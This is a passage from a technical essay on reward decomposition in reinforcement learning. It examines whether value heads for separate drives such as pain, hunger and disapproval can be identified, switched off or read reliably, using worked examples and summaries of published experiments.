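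The pain head has correctly learned that a request for help leads to pain, but the agent would feel no pain on the visit if it didn't mind disapproval. An observer who reads only those forecasts would wrongly conclude that disapproval has nothing to do with the visit.

Separate forecasts for each available action, which reinforcement learning researchers call Q-values, show why the agent chose one over another. Carrying has a forecast of 2 for pain and 0 for disapproval, while refusing has 0 for pain and 3 for disapproval. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition* (Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, 2019) explains a choice by subtracting one action's component values from the other's. Here, the agent accepts 2 more units of pain to avoid 3 units of disapproval.

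The agent's choices can also create a correlation between the signals. Suppose half the loads are heavy and would cause pain of 4 if carried. The agent now refuses the heavy loads and carries the light ones, so every visit brings either pain or disapproval but never both, and the two signals have a correlation of −1 across visits. This correlation comes from the agent's drive weights. It would vanish if the weight on disapproval were high enough for the agent to carry every load, or low enough for it to carry none.

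### Which policy each head assumes

In many designs the heads learn Q-values, and the error formula then needs a forecast for the next action as well as the next state. The designer has to decide which next action to use. The options lead to very different forecasts for a visit to the neighbour, here with light loads only:

| Next action used to train each head | Pain | Disapproval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
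| Best action for the weighted total | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Action the agent really takes, if it refuses 10% of the time to explore | 1.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 |
| Random action | 1 | 1.5 | −2.5 |
| Best action for that head alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No visit can have a total of 0, since the agent must either carry the logs or refuse. The last row has that total because it adds the pain head's estimate for refusing to the disapproval head's estimate for carrying.

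In the other rows, both heads assume the same behaviour, so their weighted sum is the true value of that behaviour. van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, prove this for random behaviour. If each head instead chooses its own best action a, the most that can be said is

Σ max m_i Q_i(a) ≥ max Σ m_i Q_i(a)

where each maximum is over the available actions. The two sides are equal only if some action is best for every head at once. In the example the left side is 0 and the right side is −2. Heads that each assume their own best policy therefore make the future look too good whenever the drives conflict.

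This can paralyse an agent. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that can wait or go to one of two goals, where reaching either goal ends the episode. If each goal is worth 1 and γ is 0.9, going to a goal has a value of 1. Waiting appears to be worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each head's value is calculated as if the agent will go to that head's goal next. The agent therefore waits forever and gets nothing. The paper compares it with Buridan's ass, the donkey that is equally hungry and thirsty and dies because it can't choose. The donkey only needs a way to break a tie, but this agent prefers waiting to either goal, so adding some randomness to its choices wouldn't cure it.

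They found the same behaviour in a maze game with fruit to collect and two ghosts to avoid. When γ was 0.9 and each head assumed the agent would follow that head's own best policy, the agent went straight to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. When the heads assumed the agent would follow its joint policy, it learned to play almost optimally. Lowering γ to 0.4 also prevented the paralysis, but the agent then coped badly when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

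Russell and Zimdars identified the underlying problem in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2003). They studied an agent made of several learners, each with its own reward, and a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest summed value. The agent as a whole behaves suboptimally if each learner uses Q-learning, which assumes that the agent will next take the action that learner values most. It reaches a globally optimal policy if the learners instead use Sarsa, which learns from the action the agent takes next.

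van Seijen and colleagues knew that their heads' optimal values generally don't add up to the optimal value of the whole task. They accepted this because they wanted fast learning, and a head that is concerned with one piece of fruit can ignore most of the game. Their method beat human scores at Ms. Pac-Man. For someone who wants to read the heads, though, the discrepancy matters more than the score.

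Juozapaitis and colleagues demonstrated this in a small grid world with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. When the agent trained with van Seijen's method stood directly below the treasure, it walked into a wall repeatedly until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, while every other action left open the possibility of fetching some gold first, so the agent's gold head gave those other actions extra value. An observer would have read "gold" as a reason for the agent's behaviour and expected it to fetch some, but it never did.

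To fix this, Juozapaitis and colleagues train every head using the next action with the highest total value. They prove that, with a table of values and the usual conditions for Q-learning, each head converges to the correct value for its own reward under the overall optimal policy. In the grid world, the heads' error fell almost to zero. The Sarsa version did about as well there, but its heads estimate values for the agent's behaviour during training, including exploratory actions. This is why the second row in the neighbour example shows disapproval of 0.3 even if the trained agent never refuses again. Reducing exploration only partly solves this, because the heads also need training on actions the agent doesn't normally choose.

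Under the joint policy, each head also needs enough information to predict what the agent will do. Laroche and colleagues prove that their joint-policy heads reach the global optimum if every head receives the full state, but the guarantee no longer holds if each head receives only part of it. A hunger head that receives only food-related cues can't predict whether the agent will leave the table to avoid a scolding. Restricting a head's inputs may keep out irrelevant cues, but it can also make the head's predictions wrong.

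Byrnes's heads learn by ordinary TD from the states the agent passes through, so they predict the consequences of its actual behaviour, as in Russell and Zimdars's Sarsa version. This is the right choice for explaining what the agent does now, but it causes trouble when a designer changes the drives.

### What remains after a drive is switched off

The neighbour example also tests the claim in *Multi-dimensional rewards for AGI interpretability and control* that designers can switch off a drive as if it had never existed. Suppose the agent is at home, deciding whether to visit. There is little to eat at home, so staying brings hunger of 1.5. Visiting brings no hunger, but it brings pain of 2 from the logs. The agent has tried both often enough to forecast them accurately, and it stays at home because −1.5 is better than −2.

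The designer now sets the disapproval weight to zero. If the agent were already at the neighbour's, the change would work as Byrnes describes. Refusing would total 0 and carrying would total −2, so the agent would refuse at once.

Removing the disapproval forecast changes nothing at home, because that forecast was already 0 for a visit. The pain head still forecasts 2, because it learned from an agent that carried logs to avoid disapproval. The visit's total therefore stays at −2, and the agent stays at home and goes hungry. An agent that had never minded disapproval would visit, refuse to carry anything and eat the meal, for a total of 0.

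Setting m_j to zero removes head j's own term exactly and immediately, but the other heads still predict the results of behaviour that drive j helped to shape. This error is in the values themselves, so it is separate from the slow adaptation of the policy that Byrnes concedes. The claim holds in full only if removing the drive wouldn't change the agent's later behaviour, or if any such changes wouldn't affect the remaining signals.

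MacGlashan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own method. Since the weights aren't part of what the heads predict, a designer can change them and get a correct evaluation of the current policy under the new weights, but not of the policy the agent will have once it has adapted to them. The evaluation is still useful because, if the forecasts are accurate, an agent that chooses by the new totals will do at least as well under the new weights as it would have done by keeping its old behaviour. In the example it does exactly as well, scoring −1.5, although it could have scored 0.

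Their measure of a drive's influence has the same gap. Ideally, they would compare the optimal action with the one that would be optimal if the drive had been absent throughout. That would require retraining the agent for every drive, so they use a single step of improvement from the current policy instead. For the agent at home, this single-step measure shows no influence of disapproval on the decision to stay, even though the full comparison shows that disapproval determines that decision.

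The agent can unlearn the old forecast if it visits the neighbour again. On arrival its policy is now to refuse, so the next forecast of pain is 0 instead of 2. If the pain head corrects half the error, its forecast for a visit falls to 1, the total rises to −1, and the agent starts visiting regularly. But it has to make that first visit through exploration or by accident. The correction takes longer if the relevant choice lies many steps ahead. Separate heads avoid this delay for the deleted drive's own term, but not for the others.

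A model-based agent could skip the unlearning by simulating its arrival and predicting that it would now refuse, but only as far ahead as it can plan in detail. Beyond that, it has to rely on stored values, which still reflect the old drive.

Heads that each assume their own best policy don't have this problem. Their forecasts don't depend on the other drives, so removing one drive leaves the remaining forecasts unchanged. In the example, they forecast no pain and no hunger for a visit, which is correct once the disapproval weight is zero. But they also forecast a total penalty of 0 before that weight was removed, when the actual penalty for a visit was 2. Joint-policy heads describe the agent's current behaviour accurately, but after removing a drive, a designer must retrain the remaining heads or have the agent plan afresh before relying on them.

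## Theory: when only a total or a mixture of the signals is available

So far, each head has received its own signal, but many learners receive only a total or a mixture. A computer game usually gives a single score, whatever the player did to earn it, and a brain may send its learning circuits a blend of several signals. A designer can still give such an agent two outputs, call them "pain" and "hunger", and train their sum to predict the total. Without further assumptions, though, this training doesn't ensure that the "pain" output predicts pain or that the "hunger" output predicts hunger.

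### Why a total has no unique parts

Write R_i = m_i r_i for the amount that signal i contributes to the total reward, so that unpleasant signals contribute negative amounts. With two signals, the agent receives only R = R_1 + R_2. Now take any function f of the agent's state, add it to one part and subtract it from the other:

R = (R_1 + f) + (R_2 − f)

Adding f to signal 1's part of the reward and subtracting it from signal 2's part leaves the total reward the same in every state. Let U_i = m_i V_i be the part of the total value V that comes from signal i, and let F be the expected discounted sum of f from a given state. The two parts become U_1 + F and U_2 − F, which still add up to V. F can be any bounded function of the state, because setting f(state) = F(state) − γE[F(next state)] shifts the values by exactly F. The pain head could therefore include a term that depends on the weather,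 as long as the hunger head subtracts the same term.

*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) describes an "endless array" of reward decompositions and gives two examples of useless ones. One splits the reward equally between the parts, and the other puts all of it in the first part.

Having only a total or a mixture of the signals is a worse problem than collinear cues, because it makes each head's forecasts arbitrary, even for states the agent visits every day. A head with its own signal forecasts correctly for familiar states even if collinear cues leave its weights underspecified.

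The learning rule still produces a particular split of the total between the heads, as it does for collinear cues. If the pain and hunger heads each store a separate value for every state and the TD error of the total trains both, each update adds the same amount to both. Heads that start at zero therefore each end up with half the total value of every state, so the hunger head gives burning a hand the same value as the pain head does.

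Knowing the signs of the signals narrows the possibilities a little. If both signals are unpleasant, a total of −5 means each contributes between −5 and 0, and a total of 0 means neither occurred. But if one signal is pleasant, a large pain and a large pleasure can also add up to −5, so those bounds no longer hold.

### Parts that depend on different cues

One assumption that narrows the choice is that each signal depends on its own cues. Let pain depend only on x, the severity of an injury, and hunger only on y, the size of a missed meal. If two different splits give the same total for every pair, then

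R_1(x) + R_2(y) = R_1′(x) + R_2′(y), and so R_1(x) − R_1′(x) = R_2′(y) − R_2(y)

The left side depends only on x and the right side only on y, so if every x occurs with every y, both sides must equal the same constant. The parts are therefore unique except that a constant can move from one to the other. Statisticians usually fix this constant by requiring each part to average zero, as *Minimax Additive Regression under Unknown Dependent Designs* (2026) describes. For innate signals, a more natural choice is to set pain to zero when there is no injury.

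Signals that tend to occur together can meet this condition, but only if their cues sometimes occur separately. Suppose an injury contributes −3 and a missed meal −2. An agent that has only had days with both or neither has seen totals of −5 and 0, which fit any pair of contributions that add up to −5. A single day with an injury but no missed meal gives a total of −3, which determines both contributions. The cues can still be correlated. *Minimax Additive Regression* allows dependent inputs and requires only that no function of one input can be rewritten as a sum of functions of the others.

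Statisticians use the term "concurvity" when such a rewriting is possible. It extends collinearity from straight lines to curves. According to *Additive Models with Trend Filtering* (2017), Buja and colleagues had shown by 1989 that the parts of certain additive models are unique if there is no concurvity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that even an approximate rewriting makes the parts unreliable.

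The parts of the total also have to be estimated jointly, because the difference in the average total between days with and without an injury can include hunger as well as pain. Suppose the earlier record of 100 days, ten of them with only one of the two cues, recorded missed meals instead of scoldings. The average total is −4.8 with an injury and −0.2 without one. Pain accounts for −3 of the −4.6 difference and hunger for the other −1.6, because missed meals are more common on days with injuries. *When Are Neural Interaction Discoveries Real?* (2026) proves more generally that when two inputs are dependent, the average output at each value of one input includes whatever part of the other's effect that input can predict.

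Future reward also makes the signals harder to separate, because an event that causes pain now can cause hunger later. Suppose that an injury brings pain of 3 now and makes the agent miss its next meal, one step later, which brings hunger of 2. Meals can also be missed for other reasons. With drive weights of −1, γ = 0.9 and no later mishaps, an injury has a total value of −3 − 0.9 × 2 = −4.8, a missed meal has a value of −2, and both together have a value of −6.8. The total value splits into an injury part and a meal part, but the injury part includes −1.8 from hunger as well as −3 from pain.

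If an environment consists of several processes that evolve independently, each with its own reward, the total value is a sum of one term per process. *On the Limited Representational Power of Value Functions* (Cheikhi and Russo, 2024) shows that the converse fails. For any such sum, and however the processes influence one another, some reward function produces exactly that sum as the total value. So an observer who finds that the total value separates by cue can't infer that injuries and meals are unconnected, or that each term is the value of one signal.

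### Parts that the agent can obtain separately

Grimm and Singh don't assume that anyone knows which cues belong to which signal. They look for parts that an agent could collect one at a time. Let U_i(π_j) be the discounted amount of reward i that the agent collects when it follows the best policy for reward j, averaged over starting states. In its simplest form, their method maximises

J = Σ U_i(π_i) − Σ U_i(π_j), where the second sum covers all pairs with i ≠ j

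A neural network divides the reward in each state into parts whose shares add up to one, and other networks learn the best policy for each part. The first sum favours parts that are worth pursuing, which keeps any part from being zero everywhere. The second penalises parts that the agent picks up while pursuing another part.

The researchers tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with a reward in each corner. With four parts, the method could assign one corner to each. With two parts, it separated the corners into two halves of the grid. Some runs collapsed early in training. One put all four corners into a single part, and another put three corners into one part and the fourth into a second. These runs had lower values of J, so the researchers could recognise them. To make collapse rarer, they gave extra weight to the part with the lowest value. For their main experiments, they also trained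 four decompositions and kept the one with the highest J. On the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest, the parts mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen.

These parts are sensible, but they aren't necessarily drives. Suppose an agent can attend a harvest supper, with food worth 3 and approval worth 2, or a wedding, with food worth 2 and approval worth 3, but not both. If the parts are food and approval, the best policies collect 3 + 3 of their own rewards and 2 + 2 of each other's, so J is 6 − 4 = 2. If the parts are "everything at the supper" and "everything at the wedding", each policy collects 5 of its own reward and none of the other's, so J is 10 − 0 = 10. The method therefore splits the reward by event, even though food and approval are the real signals.

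Grimm and Singh also prove that, under certain conditions, the best decomposition never divides the reward in a state between two parts. Their Atari results came close to this, with averages from 0.94 to 0.995 on a scale where 1 means that every reward goes entirely to one part. If one event brings pain and hunger together, a method with this property has to assign the whole amount to one of them. Co-occurring signals therefore violate the assumption that each state's reward belongs to a single part, and more training would only bring the method closer to a wrong, all-or-nothing split. The method also has to restart the environment from chosen states many times, which a designer can do in a game but not in an agent's ordinary life.

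*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed the need for restarts. Its network predicts a probability distribution for each part of the future reward and combines these into a distribution for the total. An extra term in the objective pushes the parts to favour different actions, to avoid trivial splits such as half and half. In Seaquest, where the player controls a submarine, one part was larger when the submarine surfaced to refill its oxygen and deliver divers, and the other when it shot sharks. An agent that followed only the second part hunted aggressively and soon ran out of oxygen.

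The network assumes the parts are independent when it combines their distributions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they usually aren't, but a version that modelled the dependence performed much worse, which they attribute to the amount of data it needs. When signals occur together, the independence assumption can rule out the correct decomposition. Suppose a path ends half the time in a fall that brings both pain of 3 and hunger of 2, and otherwise in nothing. The total is then −5 or 0. Two independent parts that both vary always produce at least three different totals, so one part must carry all the variation while the other stays constant, and the network would have to assign the pain and the hunger to the same part.

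Lin and colleagues call the sub-rewards arbitrary because the agent observes only their total. Their agents scored better than Rainbow, a strong earlier design, on six games, but that isn't evidence that the agents found the real sub-rewards. In Seaquest, the sharks and the surface are also in different places, which may make their rewards easier to separate than signals that occur together.

### Statistically independent sources

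Independence between the sources is more useful for separating them when there are several recordings. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers hidden sources from recordings that mix them, such as two voices from two microphones in the same room. It assumes that each recording is a weighted sum of the sources, written x = A s, where x is the vector of recordings, s is the vector of sources, and the mixing matrix A contains the weights. If A is invertible, the sources are independent, and at most one of them has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the recordings determine both A and the sources, except for the sources' order and scale.

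Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, explains why Gaussian sources are an exception. If two of them are independent and have equal variance, their joint distribution is the same after any rotation, so the data cannot be used to identify the original axes. Forré also shows why sources cannot be separated from a single total. With one recording, the mixing matrix A has a single row, so all its columns are multiples of one another. Sources whose columns are related in this way can be merged into one without changing the recording.

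Even where ICA works, it doesn't label the sources. It recovers them in no fixed order, so someone still has to work out which one is pain. ICA also assumes that the sources are independent, and signals that tend to occur together aren't.

*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) shows that the independence assumption can be relaxed to "pairwise mean independence" in all but special cases. This requires that knowing the value of one source never changes the expected value of another. Pain and hunger could satisfy it even if both varied more widely on stressful days. But it still implies that the sources are uncorrelated, so the relaxation doesn't help when pain makes hunger more likely. If even one pair of sources violates the requirement, the higher-order statistics that the method relies on generally no longer determine the sources.

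Correlated sources can be recovered from their mixtures if their strengths vary enough between datasets. *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures* (Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues, 2026) considers several datasets, or "domains", that differ only in how strongly each source contributes. The sources may depend on one another in any way, but that dependence and the mixing matrix must be the same in every domain. The matrix must also have full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted sum of the others. The covariances of the recordings then determine the sources up to order, scale and, in some cases, sign.

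Their proof requires 5 suitable domains for two sources, 15 for three and 70 for five, which they describe as a worst case. In simulations with ten correlated sources, 20 domains and 5,000 samples per domain, the recovered sources had an average correlation of 0.999 with the true ones, compared with 0.783 for FastICA, a standard method that assumes independence. With only 200 samples per domain, the new method's average correlation fell to 0.900. When the sources were independent, FastICA was slightly better.

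Xu and colleagues also applied the method to brain scans of 565 people, treating each person as a domain, and found components with correlations of up to 0.96. The older methods returned almost uncorrelated components from the same scans, as their assumptions require. The true components are unknown, so the scans can't show which result is right.

The varying strengths correspond to drive weights that change by unknown amounts, for example between periods when an agent is well fed and periods when it isn't. The theorem would then apply to pain and hunger however often they coincide, but it needs at least as many recordings as signals, so a single total still isn't enough. It also needs the dependence between the signals to stay constant while the weights change. An agent that acts on its drives easily violates this, as in the example of the neighbour's logs. A designer could get round this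 by holding the agent's behaviour fixed during the recordings. (Moderate violations reduced the method's accuracy only gradually in Xu and colleagues' simulations.)

### Known drive weights that change

An observer who sees only the total can sometimes recover the separate forecasts by comparing totals under different known weights. Suppose a state has a pain forecast of 3 and a hunger forecast of 2, and both weights are −1, so the total is −5. If the designer sets the hunger weight to zero, the total for the same state becomes −3, so the observer can work out that pain is 3 and hunger is 2. Halving both weights instead would give −2.5, which adds no information because it can be calculated from the −5.

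In general, each setting of the weights gives one equation. With k signals, the settings form the rows of a matrix M with k columns. The forecasts are identifiable exactly when M has rank k, meaning that it has k rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others. In the example, the rows (−1, −1) and (−1, 0) have rank 2, while (−1, −1) and (−0.5, −0.5) have rank 1.

This method works even when pain and hunger coincide perfectly, because it needs only their weights to change relative to each other. All the other methods need the signals, or the cues behind them, to vary separately in some way. If the weights change only slightly, though, small errors in the totals cause large errors in the estimates. For example, if the hunger weight goes from −1 to −0.9 and the total moves from −5 to −4.8, an error of 0.1 in either total shifts the hunger estimate by 1, which is half its true value.

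The forecasts must stay the same while the weights change, so the agent's behaviour must also stay the same. Suppose that 2 of the 3 units of pain come from climbing a tree for fruit. Once the hunger weight is zero, the agent stops climbing, pain falls to 1, and a total value learned from the new behaviour settles at −1. An observer who subtracts one total from the other will conclude that pain was 1 and hunger 4.

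Timing is also a problem because a learned total value lags behind a change in the weights, as Byrnes complained. Hunger appears to be zero if the observer reads the total too early, but the agent may have changed its behaviour if the observer waits. It is safer to hold the behaviour fixed and let the total value settle under each set of weights.

In animals, the weights change by themselves. *Reward Bases* models an experiment in which rats could press levers for food or sucrose after eating their fill of one. In the model, satiety changes the weight on one kind of reward but not the stored forecasts. An experimenter can only estimate how much a meal has changed a rat's weights, while the designer of an artificial agent can set them.

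### Known mixtures of several error signals

The same rule applies if the signals are already mixed when they reach the heads. Suppose that there are k signals, each with its own TD error δ_i, and that the learner receives p channels, each a known weighted sum of those errors:

e = C δ

The table C has a row for each channel and a column for each of the k signals. The separate errors can be recovered from the channels only if C has rank k. Forré states this condition as C having a left inverse, a table that undoes the mixing.

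If one channel carries pain plus hunger and another carries pain plus twice the hunger, subtracting the first from the second leaves hunger. Two channels cannot separate three signals, and three channels may not be enough either. For example, three channels might carry pain plus hunger, hunger plus disapproval, and pain minus disapproval. The third is the first minus the second. If pain and disapproval each rise by 1 and hunger falls by 1, all three channels stay the same. No amount of data would reveal that change, however weakly the signals are correlated.

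A head that learns from a mixed channel can still be useful. Because TD errors add, a head trained on the pain error plus half the hunger error learns the value of pain plus half the value of hunger, provided both values use the same policy and discount. If the observer knows the mixing matrix C and it has rank k, they can unmix the heads' outputs after training. Problems arise when the observer mistakes a mixed head for a pure one or has to guess C, as is likely with biological teaching signals such as those of dopamine neurons.

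### Heads that only monitor the agent

A designer who has a working agent that learns its total value from the total reward may prefer not to rebuild it. The designer can easily train separate heads on the recorded signals and leave the agent unchanged. Each head is then trained on the right signal, but the agent's choices don't depend on any of the heads, so Byrnes's guarantee that the agent ranks plans by the weighted sum of the heads no longer applies.

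If the heads and the learned total were all perfectly accurate for the agent's policy, the weighted sum would still equal the total. In practice both have errors. To find out how much each drive contributes to the total that really moves the agent, the observer has to fit a regression of that total on the heads' outputs. These outputs now play the part of the cues, and if they are strongly correlated, the estimated shares suffer from the variance inflation described earlier. Here is a small example with true weights of −1 for both signals:

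| Plan | Pain head | Disapproval head | Correct total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 3.1 | −6.1 |

With these totals, the regression gives each head a weight of −1. If the agent has instead learned −6.0 for plan C, the fitted weights are −2 for pain and 0 for disapproval. If it has learned −6.2, they are 0 and −2. An error of less than 2% in one number can therefore make the agent look indifferent to disapproval or to pain, and the fit is perfect in both cases.

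*Challenges in interpretability of additive models* describes a remedy by Siems and colleagues (2023), who penalise correlations between the parts of an additive model during training. They report more stable estimates with little loss of accuracy. The loss could be larger for value heads. If pain and disapproval tend to occur together, accurate forecasts of them should be correlated, and penalising that correlation would make the forecasts less accurate.

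A drive with no monitor, such as fatigue, also causes omitted-variable bias. If fatigue tends to accompany pain, part of fatigue's effect on the total will be attributed to pain.

An observer who knows the drive weights can skip the regression and compare the total with the weighted sum of the heads. A large difference shows that the heads are missing something. A small difference is reassuring only for familiar states. The earlier agent's injuries and scoldings always coincide. Both of its heads give each cue a weight of 0.5, so their weighted sum for the usual bad day is −2. The agent's total value comes from a separate network, which may start from different weights and settle at −1.6 for injury and −0.4 for scolding, also giving −2 for the usual day. When the agent considers an injury with nobody around to scold it, the heads add up to −1 but the agent acts on −1.6. Neither head accounts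 for the missing −0.6, and the observer would find it only by reading the agent's total for that plan.

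## Experiments on artificial learners with several named outputs

In most of the theory so far, each head had its own parameters. In practice, designers usually put all the heads on top of the same layers, because a shared trunk takes less compute and lets each head use features learned partly by training the others. Sharing layers also gives the signals a new way to mix.

### What a shared trunk adds

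Suppose that pain equals the injury cue and disapproval equals the scolding cue. The cues are standardized and have a correlation of 0.9, there is no noise, and γ = 0. Heads with separate parameters would learn the right weights, which are 1 for the head's own cue and 0 for the other. If both cues instead pass through a shared trunk with a single unit, the trunk can send the heads only one number, a weighted sum of the cues, and each head can only rescale it.

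The number that minimises the heads' combined squared error is the average of the two cues, and both heads output it unchanged:

V_pain = V_disapproval = (injury + scolding) / 2

The pain head's error is then half the difference between the cues, which has a variance of (1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) / 4 = 0.05. Each head explains 95% of the variance in its own signal even though both heads compute the same function, so accuracy doesn't show that they have separated. If the cues later became uncorrelated, each head would explain only 50%.

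A shared trunk also lets the size of one signal affect another signal's head. If we record disapproval in units a third as large, its numbers triple, errors in predicting it add more to the training loss, and the trunk gives more weight to the scolding cue. The pain head then has a weight of 0.09 on injury and 0.84 on scolding, yet it still explains 84% of the variance in pain. With separate parameters, the units of disapproval would not affect the pain head.

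Real trunks have many more units, and here a second one would be enough to separate the heads perfectly. But the second unit only accounts for the last 5% of the variance, and a penalty on large weights can make it not worth having. For linear heads without a trunk, the earlier penalty of 0.1 reduced the difference between a head's two weights from 1 to 0.5. If the same penalty applies to the trunk's weights as well, the best fit has no difference at all, however many units the trunk has. Both heads output 0.47 times the sum of the cues. (Penalising the squares of two successive layers amounts to penalising the size of their product, which eliminates weak patterns completely instead of shrinking them.)

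### Training on the parts or on their sum

The most direct comparison of separate and summed training comes from finance. Chistiakov and Yanovich (2026), in *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning*, simulated an agent that decides how much of an account to put into each of two artificial assets. Its critic has four outputs, one for the return and one each for penalties on losses from the account's peak, on turnover and on estimated risk. In one version each output learns from its own component, while in the other the same critic learns only from the total. Both versions have the same total utility and starting weights, and in both the part of the agent that chooses actions learns from the total error.

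The critic has 468 parameters, exactly the number needed for its 24 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and four outputs, so the outputs appear to share the hidden layer. If one output is too high by 1 and another too low by 1, the errors cancel in the total, so training on the total changes nothing, whereas training on each component changes the shared layer to correct both errors.

Over 30 paired runs, separate training gave worse results when the market's riskiness changed during the test. The agent's average return, after a deduction for variability, was 0.062 basis points (hundredths of a per cent) lower per step, with an interval from 0.024 to 0.113. Its largest loss from a peak was greater by 1.5% of the account. In a market that didn't change, the difference was too uncertain to favour either version.

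Chistiakov and Yanovich hypothesise that some components are noisy or hard to predict, and that fitting them draws the shared features towards unstable correlations. The cause could also be the size of the gradients, the optimiser, or the different experience that each version collects once its behaviour changes. If the hypothesis is right, separate training would itself make heads more likely to rely on correlations that don't last, which would make their labels less reliable. But the experiment measured trading results, not which inputs each output relied on. The component version also did worse than a fixed rule that always requested 25% of the account for each asset, so the result may not apply to a more capable learner.

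The more successful version doesn't help an observer who wants to read the individual heads, because its four outputs learned only from a total, which can be divided among them in many ways.

Another experiment in the same paper suggests a smaller drawback. Small networks predicted the results of trades, either learning some quantities directly or calculating them from two other predictions. When both the market and the quality of execution shifted, the average error for one measure of trading cost was 4.40 basis points when learned directly and 5.29 when calculated. For the net result of the trade, the errors were 6.20 and 6.43. An agent with value heads always calculates its total from the parts, so the total may be somewhat less accurate, but an observer can read the parts.

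Other researchers have avoided such a loss in performance. MacGlashan and colleagues split the value function of soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for continuous control, and compared it with the original on eight simulated tasks. Their first version did significantly worse, for two reasons. First, soft actor-critic keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Doing this separately for each component made the total too low, so they instead used all the component estimates from the network with the lower total. Second, the heads' updates to the shared layers conflicted, most seriously in a task with a four-legged walker, so the researchers added a method that adjusts each update to help the component that would otherwise benefit least. With both changes, the split version slightly outperformed the original overall.

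*Reward-Wise Value Estimation for Multi-Reward Optimization in Large Language Models* reports that a single critic with one head per reward consistently improved performance on mathematical problems and multi-step searches. So separate heads can help or hurt performance, depending on the task and the training method. These scores do not show whether the heads rely on the right cues, since the identical heads in the trunk example would also have scored well.

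### When the rewards depend on different inputs

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, gave a robot's critic one head for completing the task and one for grasping, on a shared trunk. Following van Seijen and colleagues, they say this design should help when each reward component depends on a small set of state variables, mostly different from those the other components depend on. In their robot, the task reward depends mainly on the front camera and the arm's position, and the grasping reward on the wrist camera and the gripper's state.

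Their system raised the success rate for picking up and placing a tennis ball from 60% to 80%, for doing the same with a banana from 60% to 90%, and for moving a simulated block from 25% to 95%. They also redesigned how the arm and the gripper learn together, so the separate heads alone may not explain these gains.

The two rewards probably often arrive together, because a robot that drops the ball can't place it. This may not be a problem if the rewards depend on different sensors. The same may be true of pain and hunger, since an agent can sense an injury and an empty stomach separately. Pain and disapproval are harder to tell apart if the same clumsy act causes both.

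The condition also applies to rewards, not to values. A robot that has lost its grip is less likely to complete the task, so an accurate task head also has to respond to the state of the gripper. Likewise, an accurate hunger head has to respond to an injury that will make the agent miss its next meal.

Some rewards can't be fully separated, because one is a precondition of another. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to write programs and rewards them for valid syntax, successful compilation, running without errors and passing every test. The method has no value heads. If it had one for compiling and one for running, they could learn from programs that compile and then crash, but never from programs that run without compiling, because no such programs exist.

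### Comparing the parts with what happened

MacGlashan and colleagues also used value components to find faults in an agent's design. In a game where the agent lands a spacecraft, they compared each component's forecast with the reward that followed. Most forecasts matched, but the one for a successful landing stayed flat at the end of the game. The simulator waited many steps after touchdown before giving the landing reward, and nothing the agent could observe changed during the wait. When they added an input for the time since the craft had stopped moving, the forecast improved.

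A crash can only bring a penalty, but once the agent had learned to land, its forecast for crashing wavered around zero and was sometimes positive. Forcing this forecast to stay negative made it easier to interpret but didn't change how well the agent learned to play.

In a third case, a two-legged walker stood still early in training. The researchers' measure of influence showed that the penalty for falling dominated its decisions, while its forecast for moving forward was close to zero. When they raised the weight of the falling penalty gradually from 0.01 to 1, the walker made more progress early on.

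Named components were useful in these cases. A single total would have hidden the first two faults, and the third case shows that drive weights are useful during training. But neither comparing forecasts with results nor measuring influence would have revealed that the earlier disapproval head relied on missed meals.

### Correlated factors in a network without labels

Research on image networks can help us find out what a trunk stores when two properties are correlated. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2020), Träuble, Creager and colleagues trained 4,260 networks that compress an image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it. Researchers hope that each number will represent one property, such as an object's size, and call a network "disentangled" if this happens. Earlier studies had mostly used images whose properties varied independently, but Träuble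 and colleagues made pairs of properties correlate, such as an object's size and the viewing angle.

They scored how difficult it was to separate two properties from the network's internal numbers, where a higher score means more entanglement. In the images with correlated size and angle, the results were:

| Correlation between size and angle | Score for size and angle | Typical score for other pairs |
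|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Medium | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Weakest | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| None | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The effect was smaller in two other sets of images. At the strongest correlation, the correlated pair scored 0.17 and 0.20, compared with 0.13 and 0.16 for other pairs. Measures of disentanglement that averaged over all properties did not reveal the problem, so an observer has to examine the correlated pair itself.

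Träuble and colleagues also prove that the training objective favours entanglement. These networks are built on the assumption that their internal numbers are independent. If the properties in the images are correlated, a network with one number per property would assign too much probability to rare combinations, so only an entangled network can match the data perfectly.

In the network the researchers examined most closely, one number followed the trend that size and angle shared, and another followed the deviations from it. These correspond to the sum and the difference in our trunk example. Suppose one unit in the trunk holds half the sum of injury and scolding, and another holds half the difference. A pain head can then add the two units to recover the injury, and a disapproval head can subtract the second from the first to recover the scolding. An entangled trunk therefore makes the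 heads inseparable only if it drops the difference. Träuble and colleagues' networks had kept the difference, since the one they examined could even reconstruct images with combinations of size and angle that had never occurred in training.

This explains why a small amount of supervision undid much of the entanglement. With labels for 100 images, a linear regression from the two entangled numbers to the two properties lowered the strongest score from 0.38 to 0.17, and 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. A linear value head performs much the same regression with far more labels, because the innate signal provides one at every step.

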